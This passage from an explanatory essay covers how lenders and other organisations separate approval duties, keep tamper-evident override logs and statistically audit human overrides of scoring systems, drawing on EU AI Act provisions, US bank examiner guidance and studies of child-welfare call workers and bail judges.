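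Neither article requires different people to hold the power to override and the power to set thresholds. A lender could give both powers to one well-trained manager and still comply with both articles.

The Act requires a second person only when a remote biometric identification system, such as live facial recognition, identifies someone. The user may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can remove this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false match in these areas could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. The rule also doesn't apply to systems that only confirm a person is who they claim to be, such as a phone that recognises its owner.

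Even where it applies, the rule doesn't guarantee that the two people are independent. According to the Act's recitals, one of them can be the person operating the system, and automatically logging their separate checks can be enough. They could share a manager, and one could watch the other decide. An organisation that wants two independent approvers will need safeguards beyond those the rule requires.

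The duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including credit scoring and biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

| Rule | Legal force | On overriding a case | On changing the system |
|---|---|---|---|
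| US joint guidance, April 2026 | Non-binding | No passage on overrides | Recommends validation and independent challenge |
| OCC framework, November 2026 | Non-binding, for examiners | Asks whether overseers can really intervene | Suggests a new assessment after material changes |
| EU capital rules | Binding on banks that use their own models | Documentation, named staff, analysis by person | Independent unit, and permission for material changes |
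| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Ability to override, competent staff, two people for some biometric matches | No separation from override authority |

### Small teams, emergencies and corrupt threshold owners

A lender with six employees can't fill six separate roles. It can still use case-by-case separation for overrides and have someone from outside, such as an accountant or another branch, approve changes to the cut-off. If it buys its scoring model, it could have the vendor install changes only after two named people at the lender agree. This gives the vendor some power over the lender, and a vendor's staff can be corrupt too. Separating jobs is harder with few staff, but Barings' auditors accepted a shortage of senior staff as a reason to leave Leeson in both jobs, and the bank lost far more than it would have cost to hire someone.

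Two-person approval also delays honest corrections. If a second approver needs two days, an applicant may lose the car she wanted to buy, and the bank gains nothing if the override was sound. The bank could let one operator approve small loans and require a second only above a certain amount, as long as it checks some of the small approvals afterwards.

In an emergency, there may be no time for a second signature. Hospitals and IT departments often handle this with "break-glass" access, which lets one person act alone but triggers an immediate alert. An emergency change to a cut-off could expire after a day unless a second person confirms it. The Federal Reserve guidance similarly accepts that a bank may urgently need to use a model before validation is complete, and suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely in the meantime.

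One person should usually be able to stop an AI system, even if restarting it takes two. US supervisors have asked banks whether they have such "kill switches", according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. But stopping a system can do harm. A lender that switches off its approvals refuses everyone, so an insider could use the switch to hurt a competitor's clients or extort the bank. In immigration detention, it isn't clear whether the safe setting is to hold people or to release them. The organisation has to decide what happens after a stop before it gives anyone the power to order one.

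A corrupt threshold owner is harder to deal with than a corrupt operator, because so much of the procedure depends on her judgement. Under the role table, she can't propose, test or install a change, but she could still approve a bad request from an accomplice if the validator didn't block it. To make that less likely, she should have no influence over the validator's pay, appointment or choice of data, and the validator should be able to report directly to the board.

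She could also do harm by refusing changes. If a competitor pays her to keep the cut-off too high, she need only reject every request to lower it, and each rejection will look like caution. Two-person approval makes this easier, since either person can block a change. The organisation can require written reasons for rejections, send repeat requests to someone else, and set a date by which the board must review the cut-off, even if no one has requested a change.

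## Auditing overrides

A corrupt override can get through even when approval duties are well separated, and the organisation then has to find it. To do that, an auditor needs a record of each decision and a way to choose which of many thousands to examine.

### What the log should record

A fuller version of the log entry for the applicant who scored 188 might look like this.

| Item | Example | What an auditor can check |
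|---|---|---|
| Score, threshold and model version | 188, 200, version 7 | Whether the decision was an override under that day's rule |
| What the operator saw | A copy of the screen and the hospital records | Whether the evidence supported the decision |
| Recommendation and final decision | Refuse, approve | The direction of the override |
| Reason code and note | Informational: illness, since resolved | Whether the file supports the reason |
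| Time taken | 14 minutes | Whether anyone could have read the file |
| People involved | Operator, second approver, broker | Whether the same names keep appearing together |
| Later outcome | Repaying after 24 months | How overridden loans compare with others |

Override records can easily omit what the operator saw, which may be impossible to recreate later. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a fault made a child-welfare tool show staff the wrong risk scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, could study how staff reacted only because the displayed scores had been recorded. They could recalculate the correct scores but not reproduce the fault.

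Entries also need to keep their original labels. Lenders often attach a code to loans they approve as exceptions. The FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2007), a chapter of its credit card manual, tells examiners to check whether a bank drops or changes these codes in a way that disrupts its tracking of exceptions. Changes to the rule also need dates. The OCC's handbook *Credit Card Lending* describes a "chronology log" that lists new cut-offs and override policies alongside outside events such as a recession.

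### Who controls the log

Operators should be able to add entries but not edit or delete them. If an operator makes a mistake, she adds a correction and the original entry stays visible.

Software can also make tampering with the log easier to detect. It calculates a hash, a short string of characters, from each entry and the previous entry's hash. If someone later alters an entry, its hash no longer matches, and neither do the hashes that follow. A person with full control of the log could recalculate the whole chain, so the organisation should send the latest hash every day to someone outside its control, such as its external auditor. These measures do not prevent someone from recording a false entry.

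Threshold owners should not control the log either. Whether a decision counts as an override depends on the threshold, so an owner who could change the recorded cut-off from 200 to 185 could make last year's approvals of applicants who scored 188 look like ordinary ones. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* gives a similar reason for restricting who can alter a model's code, warning that improper changes can disguise losses or get round risk limits.

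It is better to keep the log in the audit department, under that department's own administrators. The department should also limit who can read the log, because it contains medical records and a corrupt operator could learn of an investigation from it.

### What bank examiners look for

US bank examiners have long expected lenders to track how overrides perform after the decision. According to the OCC's handbook, banks typically break down the results by the reason for the override, sales channel, score band and the analyst who approved the credit. The handbook cites model guidance that regulators have since replaced with SR 26-2, but the handbook's tracking method is still useful. Part of its invented example appears below.

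| Score | Approved | Refused | Bad loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 675 to 699 | 300 | 40 | 3% |
| 650 to 674 | 400 | 50 | 5% |
| 625 to 649 | 60 | 350 | 8% |
| 600 to 624 | 10 | 100 | 11% |
| Below 600 | 2 | 50 | 100% |

The OCC does not state the cut-off, but the sudden drop in approvals suggests it is 650. If so, the 72 approvals below 650 are low-side overrides, 12.6% of the 572 applicants in the bands below that score.

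The OCC suggests comparing low-side overrides, which are loans approved despite scoring below the cut-off, with loans that only just passed. In theory, overrides just below the cut-off should do better than loans just above it, presumably because an analyst had a good reason for each override. In the example they do worse, with 8% going bad against 5%. But 8% of 60 loans is only about five, so chance could easily account for the difference, and a bank would want data on more loans before blaming its analysts.

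The FDIC has banks track exceptions to policy both individually and in total, because exceptions that look harmless on their own can add up to a much riskier portfolio. It also treats a very low number of exceptions as a warning sign, since the policy may be too vague to set real limits. When people review an AI system's recommendations, a very low number of overrides could also mean they have stopped reading the files.

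Examiners need to analyse approvals below the cut-off score separately from refusals above it, as the FDIC's *Fair Lending Implications of Credit Scoring Systems* recommends. Its example is the Deposit Guaranty case, which the US Department of Justice settled in 1999. The bank gave loan officers broad discretion to override its credit scores for home improvement loans. White applicants were significantly more likely than black applicants to get a loan with a score below the cut-off, and significantly less likely to be refused with a score above it.

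An override rate that pools approvals and refusals could hide such a pattern completely. Suppose there are 1,000 white and 1,000 black applicants, with 500 in each group below the cut-off and 500 above it. Officers approve 40 of the white applicants below the cut-off and refuse 10 of those above it. They approve 10 of the black applicants below the cut-off and refuse 40 of those above it. The pooled override rate is 5% for both groups.

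### Finding an operator who overrides too often

Banks generally set limits on low-side and high-side overrides, according to the OCC. A bank can also set a limit for each operator, based on how much an honest operator's number of overrides would vary by chance.

If honest operators override 5% of their cases, an operator with 400 cases a quarter will make 20 overrides on average. The standard deviation, which measures the usual size of chance variation, is √(400 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 4.4. Auditors who set the threshold at three standard deviations above the average, or about 33 overrides, would review an operator who made 34 in a quarter.

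Suppose an operator adds ten corrupt overrides each quarter. His other 390 cases still produce an average of 19.5 honest overrides, so his total averages 29.5. That total exceeds 33 in only about 17.5% of quarters.

Pooling four quarters works much better. Over 1,600 cases, an honest operator averages 80 overrides, and the limit is about 106. The corrupt operator averages 118 and exceeds the limit about 91% of the time. Pooling helps because the number of corrupt overrides grows in proportion to time, while chance variation grows only with the square root of time. But the corrupt operator will have made 40 corrupt overrides before anyone notices.

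Managers could lower the limit instead, but they would then wrongly suspect more operators. The table assumes 1,000 operators, five of whom are corrupt in the way just described.

| Limit | Corrupt operators over it | Honest operators over it |
|---|---|---|
| Three standard deviations, one quarter | 0.9 of 5 | 2 of 995 |
| Two standard deviations, one quarter | 2.9 of 5 | 31 of 995 |
| Three standard deviations, four quarters | 4.6 of 5 | 2 of 995 |

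With the annual limit, roughly seven in ten suspicions would be correct, compared with fewer than one in twenty in the earlier example of watching for troubled behaviour.

Counting overrides could still miss a patient operator. The operator described earlier added two corrupt approvals to his usual 60 every month for 32 months. Even with all 32 months pooled, his total would be only about 1.6 standard deviations above the average, so the count would probably never expose him.

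### Unequal caseloads and slow changes

A single percentage limit treats operators with small caseloads unfairly, because their rates vary more by chance. A funnel plot deals with this by showing each operator as a point, with cases along the bottom and the override rate up the side. The limits are wide on the left, where caseloads are small, and narrow towards the right:

upper limit = p + 3√(p(1 − p)/n)

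Here p is the normal override rate and n is the operator's number of cases. When p is 5%, the limit is 11.5% for an operator with 100 cases, 8.3% for 400 and 6.6% for 1,600. An operator who overrides 7% of 1,600 cases is therefore over the limit, even though one who overrides 9% of 100 cases is within it.

The funnel plot doesn't account for differences between operators' cases. An operator who handles self-employed applicants may override often because the model was built for people with salaries. Assigning cases at random removes this problem and stops a broker from steering clients to a friendly operator. If the work needs specialists, auditors can compare operators within each speciality, though not when a speciality has only one operator.

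Honest operators also differ in how readily they override. If their override rates average 5% with a standard deviation of one percentage point, more than 1% of them will exceed the limit of 33 in any quarter, compared with 0.2% if they all had the same rate. An organisation should therefore measure how much its operators normally vary before setting limits, ideally using data from a period it has already audited.

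A cumulative-sum chart can find a lasting change sooner than separate quarterly limits. It keeps a running total for each operator:

new total = old total + overrides this quarter − 25

Each quarter, the bank subtracts 25 from an operator's number of overrides and adds the result to a running total, which resets to zero if it becomes negative. It uses 25 because that is halfway between the honest average of 20 and the 30 that would worry the bank. If an operator makes 28, 30 and 29 overrides in three successive quarters, he never exceeds the quarterly limit of 33, but his total rises to 3, then 8, then 12. If a total of 10 triggers a review, this method wrongly flags honest operators about as often as the quarterly limit does. It catches an operator who makes ten corrupt overrides a quarter after about three quarters on average, compared with nearly six for the quarterly limit.

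### Deciding cases again without seeing the first answer

Someone has to look at the files to identify which overrides are corrupt, because a count alone can't distinguish them from legitimate ones. In a blind re-review, a second person decides the case without seeing the first decision, so she can't simply defer to a colleague.

If software selects 10% of all overrides at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one of an operator's ten corrupt overrides is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. After a year, with 40 corrupt overrides, the chance is about 98.5%. The sample would almost certainly include at least one of the patient operator's 64 corrupt approvals, even though his override rate looked normal.

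The reviewer may not recognise a corrupt override even when it is in the sample. If the file contains a good forgery, she may approve the loan too. If she disagrees with half of the corrupt overrides she sees, the chance that she disagrees with at least one of them falls to 40% for a quarter and 87% for a year. She will also disagree with some honest overrides, because borderline cases are hard, so one disagreement proves very little. Auditors therefore need to look at how often reviewers disagree with each operator over time.

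Re-review also works for refusals, which leave no loan outcome to check.

Lenders have used second reviews for decades, though not always blind ones. In 2003, Chris Aldridge of Fifth Third Bank wrote in Community Investments that a committee met weekly to review every mortgage the bank had refused to a minority applicant. Its members, who included the manager of the mortgage business, knew that each application had been refused. Such a review can reverse wrongful refusals, but it would not catch a corrupt approval. In the same collection, LaCour-Little described a process closer to an audit, in which staff test samples of actual transactions, measure the share with defects and report it to management.

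The sample also needs to include cases where the operator agreed with the system. If reviewers received only overrides, they could work out the operator's decision from the system's recommendation, and the review would no longer be blind. Agreements can also be corrupt. A competitor may pay an operator to let wrong refusals stand, or someone may have altered an applicant's credit report so that the system recommends approval.

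Most organisations could review only a small share of agreements because there are so many. If the bank's 1,000 operators each made 20 overrides and 380 agreements a quarter, reviewing 10% of the overrides and 2% of the agreements would mean checking 2,000 and 7,600 files respectively. At 20 minutes a file, the bank would need about seven full-time reviewers. If an operator made ten corrupt agreements in a quarter, the 2% sample would have only an 18% chance of including at least one of them. If he made 40 over a year, the chance would be 55%.

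### Planted test cases

An organisation can test operators by creating cases whose answers it knows and placing them in the operators' queues without notice. This helps because reviewers may not know the right answer to a real case. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The software alerts the screener if she misses it, and the airport can record how often each screener succeeds.

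Planted threats may also help screeners pay attention. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports a laboratory experiment in which volunteers searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Real bombs are much rarer than that, but planted images mean that screeners encounter threats more often. The experiment can't show how much this helps at an airport.

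The dangerous command that Anthropic showed to its paid testers, few of whom refused it, was also a planted test case.

A lender could plant test applications, such as one with an obviously altered hospital letter and one with genuine records that justify an override. Using both would show whether an operator can tell good exceptions from bad ones, without rewarding whoever refuses most. The lender would have to remove the test cases before they reached a credit bureau or the retraining data, and it should tell staff that it runs such tests.

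A few planted errors are not enough to judge one operator. Someone who catches 80% of them in the long run will catch five or fewer out of ten about 3% of the time. Each test also takes time away from a real case, which matters more at a child-abuse hotline than at a bank.

Planted cases are good at finding operators who are tired, careless or poorly trained, but bad at finding bribed ones. An operator who takes money from one broker has no reason to mishandle an invented application from somebody else, and may score better than his honest colleagues.

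### Good and bad overrides at the same rate

Two operators who each override 20 cases a quarter look identical on a funnel plot. If 16 of one operator's overrides correct an error and only eight of the other's do, the first has improved the bank's decisions and the second has made them worse. To judge fairly, auditors need to know whether operators override the system when it is wrong.

The Allegheny County fault gave researchers a rare chance to find out. Call workers there decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect should be investigated. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20. If the tool rated a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, it marked the report for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss it. The fault fed wrong information into some of the calculations, often replacing a family's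 history with zeros.

De-Arteaga and colleagues analysed 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017, leaving out those where workers had no choice. After the tool's introduction, workers investigated 66% of the reports it displayed as mandatory, and 57% of those whose correct score would not have triggered that label. They were therefore more likely to overrule the tool when it was wrong, although even then they usually followed it.

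Workers did better when the tool underestimated the risk. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the rest. They seem to have had good reason, since more than half of the investigated families with underestimated scores later received services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

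A follow-up paper by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, is more cautious. The fault did not affect reports at random, so those with wrong scores may have differed from the others in ways that workers would have noticed anyway. Only 41 reports wrongly carried the mandatory label in this version of the data. Workers investigated these more often than similar reports without the label, and there is slight evidence that some of those investigations were unnecessary. Overall, there is strong evidence that workers noticed risks missing from the scores, but only weak evidence that they resisted false alarms.

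The follow-up also compared the workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone at the same overall rate of investigation. The tool would have selected 66% of reports involving black children for investigation and 51% of the others. Workers who used the tool selected 62% and 53%, so their departures from it narrowed the gap from 15 percentage points to 9.

The call workers had advantages that other operators may lack. They could see the county's original records, including information the tool had wrongly replaced with zeros, and many had learned the job before the tool existed. A new employee who saw only a score might have followed it.

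*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by the economists Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, reports much worse results for US bail judges, who decide whether defendants stay in jail before trial and can override an algorithm's recommendation. As with loans, courts learn whether someone would have misbehaved only if a judge releases them. Courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore use the defendants whom lenient judges released as evidence about those whom strict judges detained.

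"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion", a study of bail decisions, found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these did no better than overriding at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness when they overrode it. They seemed to make better use of information the algorithm lacked and to overreact less to striking events.

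The two studies are consistent. The call workers were overriding a tool with broken inputs, whereas the judges were overriding one that worked, so the judges had fewer mistakes to find. The judges' results are a strong reason not to assume by default that an override is a correction. They are also a reason not to ban overrides, since a ban would have stopped the best judges as well as the worst. A court or bank with enough cases could measure the results of each person's overrides and give more discretion to those who use it well.

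### Auditing a change of threshold

Auditors also need to check whether a new threshold has rewarded corrupt overrides. The simplest method is to rerun old cases under the new threshold and list everyone whose recommendation would change. When lenders combine scores in a new way, they call the applicants who move in or out of the approved group "swap sets".

Suppose a bank wants to lower its cut-off score for recommending loans from 200 to 185. Last year, 900 applications scored from 185 to 199, and operators approved 150 of them by override, so the new rule would recommend loans for the other 750. The auditor sorts these 750 by district, product and broker. One broker supplied 4% of all applications, so about 30 of the 750 might be expected to come from his clients, but 225 do.

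The auditor then looks at who made the 150 overrides that prompted the request. One operator made 60 of them, 45 for clients of the same broker. Across all operators, the low-side override rate in this range was 16.7%, up from 11% the year before. Without this operator, who handled 100 of the 900 cases, the rate was 11.3%, so almost all of the rise that had made the model seem too strict came from one person.

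There may be an innocent explanation, such as that the broker works with recent immigrants whose short credit histories the model judges badly, and the operator speaks their language. But the bank should re-review those 60 overrides before it changes the rule, and decide whether the evidence is strong enough without them. The replay can't show whether the 750 people would repay, so the bank would still need an experiment with random approvals to find out.

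A replay would also have been useful when ICE changed its detention tool in January 2014. Officials could have rescored old cases with the new version and counted how many people lost a recommendation of release and how many gained one. Similarly, when a bank's managers revise a lending policy because staff keep making exceptions to it, the FDIC expects examiners to assess how the revision affects the bank's risk.

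Auditors can look for slow drift by continuing to measure decisions against an old threshold. In the earlier example, recorded overrides halved over seven quarters as the threshold drifted, but departures from the original threshold of 60 rose from 1% of cases to 5.7%. Operators' decisions had moved away from the old rule, even though the official override rate made them appear to have moved closer to it. Auditors cannot tell from the 5.7% figure who caused the drift, because it includes everyone who followed the new recommendations.

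### How operators and auditors may respond

Monitoring overrides can push honest operators to accept wrong recommendations, as can setting a target for the override rate. Reviewing a sample of accepted recommendations helps, because a reviewer may then catch operators who accept wrong recommendations as well as those who override correct ones. Auditors can also tell operators when a re-review supports their override. Neither measure will help much if managers treat every query as an accusation.

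A corrupt operator who knows the limit also knows how much he can get away with. A quarterly limit of 33 leaves room for 13 corrupt overrides on top of the usual 20, or 52 a year, while the pooled annual limit of 106 leaves room for 26. Keeping the exact figure secret may not work for long, since staff talk about who has been questioned. Random re-review is better because even a single corrupt override might be checked. A 10% sample has a 94% chance of including at least one of those 26 overrides.

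An operator who exceeds the limit may be corrupt, but she may also have harder cases, be the target of a skilled forger or be as good as the best bail judges. Exceeding the limit is therefore a reason to review her files but doesn't prove wrongdoing. A sensible next step is to send a larger sample of her decisions for blind re-review, mixed with other people's, without telling the reviewers why. If they mostly agree with her, the matter can end without an interview or a mark on her record. If they don't, investigators still have to find out whether she was bribed, deceived, biased or mistaken.

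Auditors are insiders too. An auditor could bury a finding for money, warn a friend or threaten an honest operator with an investigation. The organisation can limit these risks by letting software choose the sample, having a second auditor re-examine some of the files the first one cleared, and recording every search of the override log. Planted cases can test auditors as well as operators. Eventually, though, the organisation has to rely on someone whom nobody inside it checks, usually an external auditor or a regulator, and their checks are also partial. For example, the FDIC tells its examiners to review selected parts of a bank's own model validation work rather than validate the models themselves, so a corrupt auditor with tidy paperwork might get past them.
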